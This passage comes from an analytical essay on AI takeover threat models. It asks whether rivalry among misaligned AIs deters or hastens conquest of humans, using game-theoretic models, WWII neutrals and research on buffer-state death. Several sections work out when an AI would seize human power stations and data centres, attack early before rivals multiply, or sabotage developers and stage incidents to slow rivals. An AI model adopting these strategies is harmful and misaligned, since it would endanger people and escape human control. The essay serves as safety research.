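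Additional rivals have a similar effect. An AI that wants to be the only survivor has to divide its resources to disable all of them, and any of them may attack it first. If it had an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all four would be about 41%. The outcomes would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, because the AI might then disable several at once by exploiting one flaw. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think greater variety among AIs would make it harder for one to defeat the rest.

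These results have mixed implications for humans. If every AI concentrates on defending itself, the balance among them is more stable, but A also has less to fear while its forces are away. Having more rivals partly offsets this. With five rivals, each with only a 5% chance of attacking during A's exposure window, there would be a 22.6% chance that at least one attacked, slightly more than A could accept in the example with 30 units. However, each of the five would also have to worry about its own exposure while it fought A.

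The exposure window may not exist if a completed defence stops all later attacks, as it does in this model. A could finish its defences first and then send everything it had against humans, losing only time. Repairing software flaws might come close to this kind of defence, but guarding power lines and chip plants would not, because A would have to keep the guards there while it attacked humans.

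Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think their model fits a conflict between AIs and humans, because lag time and takeoff time have no natural meaning for humans and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than an immediately decisive cyberattack. They recommend the economic literature on conflict for that case, and Goldstein applied the bargaining model of war to it in his own paper. If the two kinds of conflict differ as much as they think, that also supports the objection that forces sent against humans might have been of little use against B.

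### Whether an AI would hold back

A might attack despite all of these drawbacks, because a rival may be growing faster and A would then lose ground even if it held back. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional case in which two misaligned AIs that have joined forces estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. They could wait and gather more resources, but a third AI, loyal to the United States and with far more computing power, would soon leave them behind. They therefore try to provoke a war among humans that might improve their odds.

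When the United States responds with restraint, the two AIs make a deal with their rival. The deal gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth to the rival and the humans it serves. A safe three-quarters is worth far more to them than a 10% chance of everything. Poor odds and a good offer restrain them, but they cannot simply wait because the rival is growing. The story is an illustration, not evidence of what real AIs would do. Its author chose the version in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model than a war.

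An AI that cares little about the future would have less reason to protect its standing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs strongly prefer the near term, so that they would value lasting victory over a rival less. Thompson, however, warns that short-sighted AIs would treat humans worse, since they would steal immediately and ignore the later losses. Both effects could be real. A short-sighted A would be less eager to destroy B, but it would also worry less that seizing human power stations might leave it behind B in ten years.

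Deterrence would also have to work on every AI actor capable of conquest. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose from seizing power could draw all the others into conflict. If five AIs were capable of conquest and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all five held back would be about 77%. The conjecture is unproven, and rivals might stop one reckless actor before it got far. Still, a deterrent that works on a typical AI may not protect humans from an unusual one.

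### Switzerland and Sweden in the Second World War

Nazi Germany had powerful rivals and weaker neighbours whose resources it wanted, so its treatment of neutral countries offers a rough test of the argument. After France fell in June 1940, Axis-controlled territory almost surrounded Switzerland, and German staff officers drew up plans for an invasion, later called Operation Tannenbaum. An autumn draft called for 21 divisions, which the army high command reduced to 11, but Hitler never ordered the invasion.

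Invading Switzerland would have been difficult. It had mobilised more than 400,000 soldiers in 1939, out of a population of about four million. In July 1940 its commander, Henri Guisan, began concentrating the army in Alpine fortifications, and the Swiss prepared the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels for demolition. Coal from Germany to Italy passed through the Alps on these lines, so the tunnels were a large part of the country's value to an invader. By threatening to blow them up, the Swiss lowered g as well as raising c.

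But Germany was also getting a good deal from Switzerland without a war. The coal trains kept running, and Swiss factories sold Germany weapons and machine tools, many of them on credit from the Swiss government. The Swiss National Bank bought gold from Germany, including looted gold, paying in francs that Germany could spend in other countries.

The benefits of trade and the losses from invasion are separate reasons for restraint. Suppose the stronger side would gain g units of strength from conquest and lose c units in the invasion, which would also end trade that adds t units. Conquest would make it stronger only if g − t is greater than c. With g = 20 and t = 15, losing 6 units in the invasion would leave it weaker overall. Without the trade, defences would have to inflict losses of at least 20 units to prevent a net gain.

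Sweden's case helps to separate the effects of trade and concessions from those of military defence. Its army was poorly equipped in 1940, but the country sold Germany roughly eight to ten million tonnes of iron ore a year until 1943 and let German soldiers cross its territory by train. Germany did not invade Sweden either, which suggests that useful trade and concessions can do much to protect a country with weak defences. Sweden stopped the troop trains in August 1943 and cut its exports to Germany in 1944. By then it had a stronger army and Germany was losing the war, so the likely losses from an invasion probably mattered more than they had in 1940.

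The timing of Germany's plans to invade Switzerland fits the idea of an exposure window fairly well. Germany's rivals were least able to exploit a diversion in the months after France fell, when Britain could not land an army on the continent and the Soviet Union still had a non-aggression pact with Germany. Germany planned the invasion in detail during those months, and the planning lapsed as it prepared to attack the Soviet Union. Eleven divisions would have equalled about 7% of the force that Germany sent east in June 1941. But Germany also left Switzerland alone when it had troops to spare, so fear of its rivals cannot fully explain its restraint. Historians still disagree about how much Switzerland's defences protected it and how much its services to Germany did.

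Trade could protect humans in the same way only if AI actors need something humans produce. Thompson suggests that they might, even if they could do every job better. An AI might leave zinc production to people because its computing power is more valuable for engineering problems. This works only as long as human workers use fewer resources than a machine would need for the same job, a condition that horses failed to meet in Mohseni's comparison. Once humans fail to meet it too, t is zero and they are protected only by how much conquest would weaken the AI.

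Rivalry did not protect every neutral country. In the spring of 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, all neutral. The Low Countries gave it a route into France, and it attacked Norway partly because it expected Britain to occupy Norway first if it waited.

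## Why an AI might seize human resources before its rivals do

A could fear, as Germany did about Norway, that a rival will move first. If B is about to seize the human power stations, the present balance will end whatever A does, so A has to compare seizing them itself with B owning them. Conquest may then be A's better option, even if A would have preferred the present balance.

### Use, denial and decline

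A might want the stations so that it can use them against B, which is the motive covered by comparing g with c. It might also want to deny them to B, even if it can't use them itself. Suppose both start with 100 units, B could take the stations for a net gain of 12 units, and A could wreck them at a loss of 8. At m = 3, A has a 43.8% chance of beating B if it wrecks the stations and a 41.6% chance if B takes them, so A would rather wreck them than let B have them, even though its g is zero. But A's chance would stay at 50% if neither side touched the stations, so wrecking them makes sense only if A thinks B is more than about 74% likely to seize them. Denial can be worse for humans than use, because an attacker that only wants to keep the stations from a rival has no reason to capture them intact or spare the people who run them.

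Finally, A might act because its position is getting worse, like the declining side in the ten-round bargaining example. If B's resources double in a year while A's stay the same, A's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 11%. A could therefore accept a gamble now that it would refuse if the balance were stable, even if B had no interest in the stations.

These motives call for different remedies. If humans rigged the stations for demolition, as the Swiss did with their tunnels, neither AI could expect to use them, so neither would need to keep them from the other. But this would do little to restrain an AI that expects its rival to overtake it and wants to defeat humans while it still can.

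### A seizure game with two rivals

Suppose two AIs can each try to seize humans' resources, which are worth 20 units, and trying uses up 15 units. If only one tries, it gets everything and nets 5. If both try, they split the resources and each nets 10 − 15 = −5. An AI that waits nets 0.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's net gain | B's net gain | A's gain minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
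| Seize | Wait | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait | Seize | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Seize | Seize | −5 | −5 | 0 |

If A judges by absolute gain, its best reply to a seizure by B is to wait, because 0 is better than −5. If A instead judges by the gap between itself and B, seizing is best whatever B does. Two actors that both judge by the gap will both seize, and each will lose 5 units while the gap between them stays at zero.

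Actors that care only about absolute gain also threaten humans. If A expects B to wait, A should seize and collect 5 units. The stable outcomes are those in which one actor seizes and the other waits. If neither knows which of them will wait, in equilibrium each seizes with probability one half, so both wait, and humans escape attack, only a quarter of the time.

If seizing uses up 25 units, waiting is best on either measure. A lone seizer loses 5 units, and two seizers lose 15 each. If B seizes anyway, A gets a 5-unit lead by waiting. In general, if A measures the gap between its gain and B's, seizing is best whenever it uses up less than the whole prize of 20. If A measures only its own gain, answering a seizure with its own leaves A better off only if doing so uses up less than 10, A's half of the prize. Between 10 and 20, A's best response to a seizure depends on which measure it uses.

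Conquest can still be attractive to an AI when it uses up more than the 20 units it gains (c > g), if its rival could conquer using fewer resources. Suppose A would use up 25 units and B only 10. If A waits, B takes the holdings and leads by 10. If A conquers first and B then stays away, A has a net loss of 5 units but trails B by only 5 instead of 10.

Few actors would care only about the gap. Grieco's formula accounts for concern about both the gap and an actor's own gain by subtracting k times the gap from that gain. When B seizes, waiting is worth −5k to A and answering is worth −5, so A answers only if k is above 1, meaning that it minds falling one unit behind more than losing one unit.

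The contest formula gives a similar result if we assume only that A wants resources. Suppose A and B will later fight to the end and the winner will take everything. If A waits, it enters that fight with 100 units against B's 105. If it answers B's seizure, both enter with 95, so A can expect 95 units whatever the value of m. By waiting, A can expect 100 units at m = 1, about 95 at m = 3, and only 78 at m = 10. An AI that wants resources for itself therefore answers the seizure only if small leads are highly decisive.

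In the game, a latecomer can take half the prize. That may be too generous, since B would defend the stations it had captured. If the first to arrive keeps everything, A would gain nothing by moving after B, but it would have more reason to move first, because it would end up 5 units ahead instead of 5 behind.

### Why rivals may not trust each other to hold back

A and B could each promise to leave humans alone. In the game above, these promises would fail even if A and B believed each other, because each does best by seizing human resources when it expects the other to wait. Distrust would matter only if both preferred mutual restraint to seizing first.

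Both actors might prefer mutual restraint if free humans were useful to them. Suppose trade with humans brings each actor 15 units and ends as soon as either attacks, and let k be 1.5. If B holds back, restraint is worth 15 to A and seizing is worth 5 + 1.5 × 5 = 12.5, so A prefers restraint. If B seizes, waiting is worth −7.5 to A and seizing too is worth −5. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to seize.

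Fear alone can raise that probability. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B wants the stations regardless of what A does. If B doesn't, A thinks there is still a 20% chance that B will attack because it is afraid of A. The total probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%, so A seizes the stations. At 40%, A would have held back.

A promise not to take something is especially hard to rely on when taking it would make the promiser stronger. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that bargain over territory in successive periods, where the division in one period determines their military odds in the next. Power stations are like such territory, because if B breaks its promise and takes them, it also becomes better able to resist punishment.

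Powell (2006) counts this, along with the advantage of striking first, among the commitment problems that can lead to war. It gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. In Powell's analysis, these problems all involve a large, rapid shift in power. If B had to capture power stations one at a time, A could respond after each loss, so B would have little to gain from capturing the first. But if B could take over the control systems of an entire grid in one night, A would have no chance to respond, and a promise would be worth much less.

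### A third actor that stays out

The result changes when a third AI, C, waits whatever the others do. Seizing again uses up 15, there is no trade, and B has seized the holdings. If A waits, it trails B by 5 and stays level with C. If A seizes too, it draws level with B but trails C by 5. The gap is the same size either way, so seizing is no longer always the best choice when judged by the gap. A's chance of winning a three-way war at m = 3 also barely changes, from 31.7% if it waits to 31.6% if it seizes.

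If A gives every rival equal weight, it should match a rival's conquest when the cost is below 15 and wait when it is above 15, with an exact tie at 15. With two abstainers the limit drops to about 13.3, and as their number grows it approaches 10, the limit for an actor that cares only about absolute gain. The pressure to match a rival's conquest therefore weakens as abstainers multiply, which parallels Snidal's result about cooperation.

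If both B and C have seized, A has even less reason to join in. B and C have split the prize and are each 5 units worse off, so A leads both by staying out.

But bystanders don't discourage the first seizure. If everyone else waits, an actor that uses up 15 units to seize 20 gets 5 units further ahead of every rival, however many there are. Each extra actor also adds one more that might attack first. And A might not give its rivals equal weight. If C is too poor or too distant to threaten A, A can ignore the gap between them and faces the same choice as in the game with two actors.

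### Attacking before stronger rivals arrive

So far, A and B have been equally strong throughout. Another argument, from online discussions of AI risk, starts from the fact that developers keep releasing new systems. If AI systems have incompatible goals, each new one endangers its predecessors as well as humans. This includes new versions of the same model, because developers may change a system's goals between versions. An AI that waits becomes stronger, but it also faces more rivals.

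In a simple version of the model, an AI's chance of final success is

P / N

where P is its chance of defeating humans and N is the number of equally strong AIs, itself included, that will then fight over the world. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year. After about 6.6 years, P reaches 100% and N is about 15, which gives the AI a 6.8% chance of final success. It should wait until then and attack immediately, because any further delay only adds rivals. A faster plan would be better even if it were riskier. If the AI could reach a 50% chance of defeating humans in three years, when N is about 3.4, its overall chance would be 14.8%.

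If P grows by 50% a year while N doubles each year, the AI's chance of final success falls from 1% to 0.75% after one year and 0.56% after two. The AI therefore does best to attack at once, even with a 99% chance of failure. This timing doesn't depend on its starting strength, so an AI that begins with a 0.001% chance of defeating humans should also attack immediately if its rivals are multiplying faster than that chance is growing.

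The AIs that improve slowly therefore have the most reason to rebel early. Most of their attacks would fail, and humans could strengthen their defences after each one, making later AIs less likely to succeed. On this argument, one AI is unlikely to prepare in secret for long in a world where many are appearing, and people would see failed attacks and sabotage first.

An AI could also try to slow the arrival of rivals, perhaps by sabotaging developers or staging an incident that frightens governments into restricting new systems. Suppose the AI in the second example spends three years on this, and the effort halves its chance of defeating humans but limits the growth of N to 20% a year afterwards. About ten years later, P reaches 100% and the overall chance is about 2%, twice that of an immediate attack. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, too many rivals exist by then, and an immediate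 attack is better.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The AIs fight until one is left, and defeating humans gives the winner no advantage in that fight. Any AI that doesn't win gets nothing, whether it dies in a failed attack or works peacefully for humans until they replace it. If peaceful work were worth 2% as much to it as total victory, a 1% chance of victory would not be enough reason to attack. The AIs might also make deals. Two systems with different goals could agree to pursue a mixture of both, weighted by their strength, for the same reason that Fearon expects rational states to find an alternative to war. Such a deal would face the commitment problems described above.

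If the assumptions hold, though, the risk of defeat described in "Why conquering humans could weaken an AI against its rivals" would not deter AIs that are falling behind, because they expect to be defeated even if they leave humans alone.

### Attacking one side to gain strength against the other

An AI (A) with good prospects could also attack humans early, to concentrate on its main rival (B) afterwards. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao, 2020) models a state with one opponent to the west and another to the east, too far apart to fight each other. A can be treated as the central state, humans as the western opponent, and B as the eastern one.

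In the model, A makes a final offer first to the western side and later to B, and each may accept or fight. If the two disputes had no effect on each other and everyone knew everyone's costs, A would offer terms just good enough to prevent a war on either side. But a quick victory in the west would let A move its forces east and demand more from B. A may therefore make the western side an offer so bad that it chooses to fight. With a simple assumption about B's cost of fighting, which A doesn't know, A does this if

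q + L / (λV) < p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂

Here q is A's present chance of beating B, q₁ is its chance after winning in the west, and q₂ is its chance after losing there. A wins in the west with probability p, and λ is the probability that the western war ends before bargaining with B begins. V is the value of what A and B are disputing, and L is the combined losses of both sides in the western war.

Suppose q is 50%, q₁ is 60%, q₂ is 40% and p is 90%. The right-hand side is then 58%, which is 8 percentage points higher than q. If V is 100 and λ, the share of such wars that end quickly, is 80%, A provokes the war whenever L is below 6.4. If λ were only 30%, the limit would be 2.4.

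The condition does not depend on the value of what the western side owns, because A can get as much of it by threats as it could expect to win by fighting. A starts the war only to become stronger against B. By the same reasoning, an AI could attack humans even after they had given in to every demand that their weakness justified, because it wants to free the forces that watch them for use against its rival.

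Nakao's model leaves out the exposure window, because in it a long war in the west does not weaken A in the east. If such a war cut A's chance of beating B from 50% to 40%, A would accept a total cost of only 4.4 with λ at 80%. With λ at 30%, A would not attack even if the war cost nothing.

B's ability to intervene matters just as much. The condition above assumes that B cannot join the western war at once, for example because it needs time to mobilise. In another version of the model, Nakao lets the eastern state join immediately, and it does so if its chance of winning is higher now than it expects it to be after the western war. With the same figures, B's chance is 50% now and 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% later, so B attacks. B would lose by waiting the same 8 points that A hoped to gain, so conquest is attractive to A if it is too quick for B to interrupt, but dangerous if it is slow.

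Germany in 1914 is Nakao's example of a central state that strikes first. The Schlieffen Plan assumed that Russia would need at least six weeks to threaten Berlin, and that Germany could defeat France in that time and then move its army east. Belgian resistance and long supply lines slowed the advance, Russia mobilised faster than expected, and Germany had to fight on both fronts for years. The central side won only three of the eight major two-front wars that Nakao lists. That record probably understates how well the strategy works, because the list leaves out cases in which a quick victory on one side prevented a war on the other.

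### Norway in 1940

Norway was neutral and weak in 1940, and lay between two powers at war. Germany depended on Swedish iron ore, and in winter much of it travelled by rail to the ice-free Norwegian port of Narvik and then by ship along the coast. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Germany at first judged that a neutral Scandinavia served it best. Britain had a reason to cut off the ore that supplied its enemy.

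The Soviet attack on Finland in November 1939 gave the Allies an opportunity. Weapons and Warfare's *Scandinavian Prelude 3 September 1939 to 8 April 1940 Part II* describes a plan the Allies adopted on 5 February 1940. Troops on their way to help the Finns would land at Narvik in mid-March and advance along the railway through the Swedish ore fields. Finland made peace before the troops could leave.

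Hitler had shown little interest in Scandinavia until he heard that Britain was considering a landing there, according to EBSCO's *Germany Invades Norway*. In December 1939 the Norwegian Nazi sympathiser Vidkun Quisling came to Berlin to propose a coup that would forestall the British, and Hitler appointed a staff to study the options. On 16 February a British destroyer, the *Cossack*, entered Norwegian waters to free prisoners from a German supply ship. Borgersrud's *9 April revised* dates the direct planning of the invasion to 21 February.

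Hitler's *Directive for "Fall Weseruebung"* (1940), issued on 1 March, gives several purposes for occupying Denmark and Norway: to "prevent British encroachment on Scandinavia and the Baltic", protect the supply of ore from Sweden, and give the German navy and air force better starting positions against Britain. These purposes include both denying the territory to Britain and using it for Germany's own war effort. The directive was top secret and only nine copies existed, so it is better evidence of Germany's motives than the government's public statements. On 8 April British ships laid mines in Norwegian waters, with troops standing by to land if Germany reacted. The German invasion fleet was already at sea and landed troops the next day.

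The case supports the argument that expecting a rival to move can lead an actor to conquer. Germany gave up an arrangement it had found satisfactory after signs that Britain would end it anyway. But Germany also wanted bases, so fear of Britain was not its only reason. Neutrality also helped Germany far more than Britain, so these were not two rivals who both preferred neutrality but failed to trust each other. Humans who traded with two AI actors could create a similar problem by supplying one with more chips or electricity. The other would have a reason to stop the trade by force, and the favoured one would have a reason to occupy the suppliers first.

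Germany conquered Norway, but it lost three cruisers and ten destroyers in the campaign, about half its destroyers, shortly before it considered invading Britain. It still had more than 300,000 soldiers in Norway when the war ended. These losses might have made the invasion a mistake compared with lasting Norwegian neutrality, but Germany's leaders thought the alternative was British control of Narvik.

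### Whether buffer states die more often

One case cannot show which incentive usually prevails. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. If rivals generally restrained each other, weak states between them should have survived at least as well as other states.

Fazal explains the conquest of buffer states as a commitment problem. Both rivals might prefer the buffer to survive, as in the version of the seizure game with trade, but neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Each therefore fears that the other will conquer it and gain strength and a strategic advantage. A weak state with only one powerful neighbour may still be conquered, but its neighbour has no need to hurry.

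Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This includes annexation and long occupation, and it can happen without a battle. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, *State Death in the International System*, the sample has 202 states since 1816, of which 50 died, 35 of them violently. It includes only states with at least 500,000 people and some form of international recognition. Fazal classed a state as a buffer if it lay between two long-standing rivals not separated by an ocean. Buffers included Belgium, Korea, Jordan and Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves.

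Fazal used a statistical model of survival to compare the risks that states faced each year, controlling for their power and alliances. According to Knowt, a buffer was about 2.4 times as likely to die violently in any year as a non-buffer that had survived equally long, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means. If a non-buffer had a 0.2% chance of violent death each year, an invented figure, its chance over 50 years would be 9.5%, compared with 21.4% for a buffer. Military power and alliances had little measurable effect on violent deaths. The result for buffers held when Fazal left out deaths in the Second World War and when she counted the European states between the Cold War blocs as buffers.

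The definition of a buffer state excludes some conquests that were also meant to keep a rival out. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916 partly because it feared that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean. The Dominican Republic did not count as a buffer because an ocean separated the two rivals. If there were many such cases, Fazal's estimate would understate the danger of being wanted by two rivals.

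The estimate could also overstate the effect of rivalry. Some states outside buffer zones had no powerful, aggressive neighbour, so they would be safer than buffers even if rivalry made no difference. The best comparison for A, B and humans would be between weak states next to one strong power and equally weak states next to two strong rivals. A buffer may also lose its independence because a war between its neighbours passes through it, as happened to Belgium in 1940, without either side wanting its resources.

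Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, proposed another explanation. They found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. Such disputes might also turn neighbours into rivals, in which case the desire for land would cause both the rivalry and the death, and the fear of being second would matter less than Fazal supposed.

Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, tested both explanations on a different sample, which concentrates on the developing world and includes groups that control territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* reports strong support for the extra danger to buffers and none for the idea that territorial disagreements explain it. Buffers were also more likely to lose wars, which accounts for part of the danger. The political scientist Gleditsch points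 out in a review that Lemke's definition of state death is unusual because it includes cases in which an armed group replaces a government. The two studies therefore measure somewhat different things, but being between rivals was dangerous in both.

Trade did not reliably protect weak states in this period. Fazal (2022) describes in *The Return of Conquest?* how African and Asian countries that had signed commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their sovereignty than countries in Latin America and the Middle East where those powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. The embassies themselves may not have protected anyone, since the colonial powers may have withheld recognition from places they already hoped to take.

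Rivalry between great powers continued after 1945, but violent state death almost stopped. Fazal estimates that the annual risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level. She attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the UN Charter and had an interest in enforcing. Nuclear weapons also made war between great powers more dangerous, and growing trade gave those powers access to resources without conquest. Lemke disputes how widely the norm worked. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) finds no decline after 1945 among sovereign states outside the developed world, although it does find one among unrecognised territories.

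Rivals have sometimes agreed to leave a buffer alone. Soviet, American, British and French forces occupied Austria after the Second World War and all withdrew in 1955, after which Austria declared itself neutral. Menon and Snyder note in *Buffer zones* that the US State Department counts creating a buffer between East and West among the achievements of the treaty that ended the occupation. Each side could watch the other's soldiers leave and would have had some warning if they came back. A or B would find it harder to detect that the other had gained control of a power grid's software.

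## How growing AI capability changes the costs and the gains

Each example so far has used invented, fixed values for g and c, but in reality both would change as AI systems improved. More capable systems might take a power station with smaller losses, which lowers c, and run it without its human staff, which raises g. They might also build so many stations of their own that taking the human ones would gain them little. Rivalry could therefore deter A from conquest at one level of capability and encourage it at another.

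### What human holdings could add

A's gain from a resource, g, depends on how much of it humans still control, how much survives the fighting, and how much works without the people who used to run it. Suppose humans control power stations that would add 40 units to A's strength in full working order. If 60% of them survive and A can run half of those without their staff, g is 40 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12. If A could run all the surviving stations, g would be 24.

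The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. An AI actor that ran on one developer's computers could therefore increase its computing power several-fold by taking everyone else's.

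The world's total AI computing capacity is growing fast. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) estimates that more than 60 of the largest data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the figure for the end of 2025.

Owning these machines is different from controlling them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies increasingly separate the users of computing from its owners. An AI could therefore direct the work of a data centre that legally belongs to an infrastructure fund. The data centre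 is still a human holding if people could take it back against the AI's resistance, for example by ending the lease or cutting off the power. In that case, seizing it would give A little extra computing but would remove the risk of losing what it already uses. If people couldn't take it back, A already has it, regardless of the contracts.

Captured chips would soon make up a smaller share of the world's computing capacity. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, chips that provide 10% of the world's capacity today will provide 3% in a year. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If total capacity grew at that rate, the share would still fall to 4%. A conflict might also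 destroy much of what A hoped to capture. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 1 gigawatt (GW) costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment accounts for roughly two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus, and if it were lost, A would be left with the buildings and power supply.

Humans control far more energy than AI computing uses. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. Data centres of all kinds took 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a government-backed projection quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* puts their share at 6.7% to 12% by 2028. At least 88% would go to other uses, so an AI that could redirect the grid would gain a great deal.

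An AI may gain less from seizing the public grid as data centres acquire their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan to build for data centres, enough to power 65% of US homes. An AI that controlled such a site would still need gas from wells and pipelines that people run.

Chip factories could be worth more to A than chips, because they would let it keep pace with B's growth. But they would be among the hardest things to use after a war. US companies design most advanced chips, plants in Taiwan make most of them, and a Dutch company supplies the most advanced lithography machines. Suppose production needs five such links in the supply chain, and each has an 80% chance of surviving a war, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is only 33%, so a factory that would add 20 units in peacetime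 would add fewer than 7 on average, unless A can replace whatever is missing.

Human labour differs from the other resources because workers can refuse or leave. As machines improve, human labour becomes less valuable to A, but A also becomes able to run captured plants without their staff. In the power-station example, that ability raises g by 12 units. If the staff's work in other jobs would have been worth less than 12 units to A, better machines make human holdings more attractive to A.

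### What conquerors have extracted from industrial economies

Until A can replace human workers, g depends on whether they would work for a conqueror. Many scholars have assumed that they mostly wouldn't, and that a modern, nationalist population would make any occupation unprofitable through strikes, sabotage and revolt. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined five occupations to find out:

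- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany, 1914–18
- the Ruhr and Rhineland under the Allies, 1923–24
- the Japanese empire, 1910–45
- western Europe under Nazi Germany, 1940–44
- eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, 1945–89

Liberman concluded that a ruthless conqueror can suppress resistance and make an industrial society work for it. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered economy is worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally's. If human holdings would add 40 units with willing cooperation, g is then 20. Conquest brought no significant rewards in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, which Liberman attributed to a lack of ruthlessness in both cases.

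These calculations leave out the fighting needed to take the territory and any response by rival states. Liberman grants that conquest typically yields no net gain once these are included. The occupations therefore provide evidence about g but little about c.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that popular resistance is less certain than most scholars had thought. But he suspects that Liberman's sample makes conquest look too profitable, because it includes only countries that an attacker defeated and occupied. Whatever made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to control, whereas Britain might have resisted an occupation as stubbornly as it resisted invasion.

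Brooks also disputes the Soviet case. According to one estimate, the Soviet empire cost as much as 3% of national output in 1980, with Eastern Europe accounting for 64% of that, or about 1.9% of output. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier put subsidies to Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Costs like these would add to c for as long as an occupation lasted. If A used up 2 units a year holding down a hostile population, a one-off gain of 20 would be gone in ten years.

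Brooks's main objection is that conquest would hurt production even if nobody resisted. In a knowledge-based economy, much of the wealth is in people's skills, so seized machines may be of little use without the workers trained to run them. Investors will not finance risky new products under a ruler who might confiscate the profits. Skilled work is also hard to supervise, because an engineer who seems idle may be shirking or thinking about a difficult problem. Close supervision tends to reduce innovation, which these economies need most.

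Production is also spread across countries. A conqueror who captures a factory for car transmissions still needs engines and body panels from abroad, and foreign customers will look for safer suppliers. Research is spread out too. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to develop a new chip together, so an invader of any one of their home countries might have captured only part of the technology. Brooks doesn't think any of these arguments is decisive alone, but concludes that together they make conquering the most advanced economies much less profitable than it used to be.

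Brooks was writing about states, but a capable AI would escape some of these problems. If it could do the engineers' work itself, it wouldn't need to know whether they were shirking. It would also find surveillance easier. Liberman argued that cameras and computerised records help an occupier coerce people, even if other information technology helps them resist.

Scattered production would be harder to overcome. To make advanced chips, A might have to take plants in several countries at once, and B might already control one of them. Brooks adds that states have less reason to conquer when their companies can easily invest abroad. Similarly, an AI that can rent a data centre, as AI developers do now, has less reason to seize it. But if AIs end up renting or buying most of what humans own, humans could be sidelined.

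### Human leverage in Mohseni's model

As AI systems improve, humans may lose both their usefulness and their ability to fight back. Mohseni represents these with two parameters. Theta (θ) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could achieve without human help. Gamma (γ) is the cost that humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of that same full output. An AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI existed only if

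x < 1 − θ + γ

where x is the share of resources that keeps humans as well off as they were. The first source of leverage, 1 − θ, is what the AI would lose without human help, and the second is what it would lose to human retaliation.

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula. A system that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human cooperation, but it could also produce ten times as much alone, so the fraction at stake stays the same. Capability matters because it may change θ and γ. The table assumes that humans need a third of all resources and can inflict a loss of 20 units of output, however productive the AI becomes.

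| AI's full output | θ | γ | Human leverage (1 − θ + γ) | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2% | 22% | No |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | No |

Mohseni proves the result on leverage but assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves. New jobs that only humans can do might keep appearing, and then θ would never reach 100%. The damage humans can do might also grow with the economy, if a larger AI had more for them to damage. Finally, x may fall, because AI could let humans live as well as before on fewer resources. If they needed only 10%, leverage of 22% would be enough to make an acceptable deal possible.

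Even then, humans might not get that deal, because the result shows only what the AI would accept. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans who need a third of the resources could in principle keep that share until θ reached 67%. But the AI's bargaining power also grows in this example, and humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 34%.

People also have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In another example, the 5% of people who control computing and its supply chain stay as well off as before until θ reaches 92%, even if the AI does not care about them at all. The other 95% start to need the AI to care about them at a much lower θ. Humanity's apparent leverage may therefore protect only the owners of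 a few companies.

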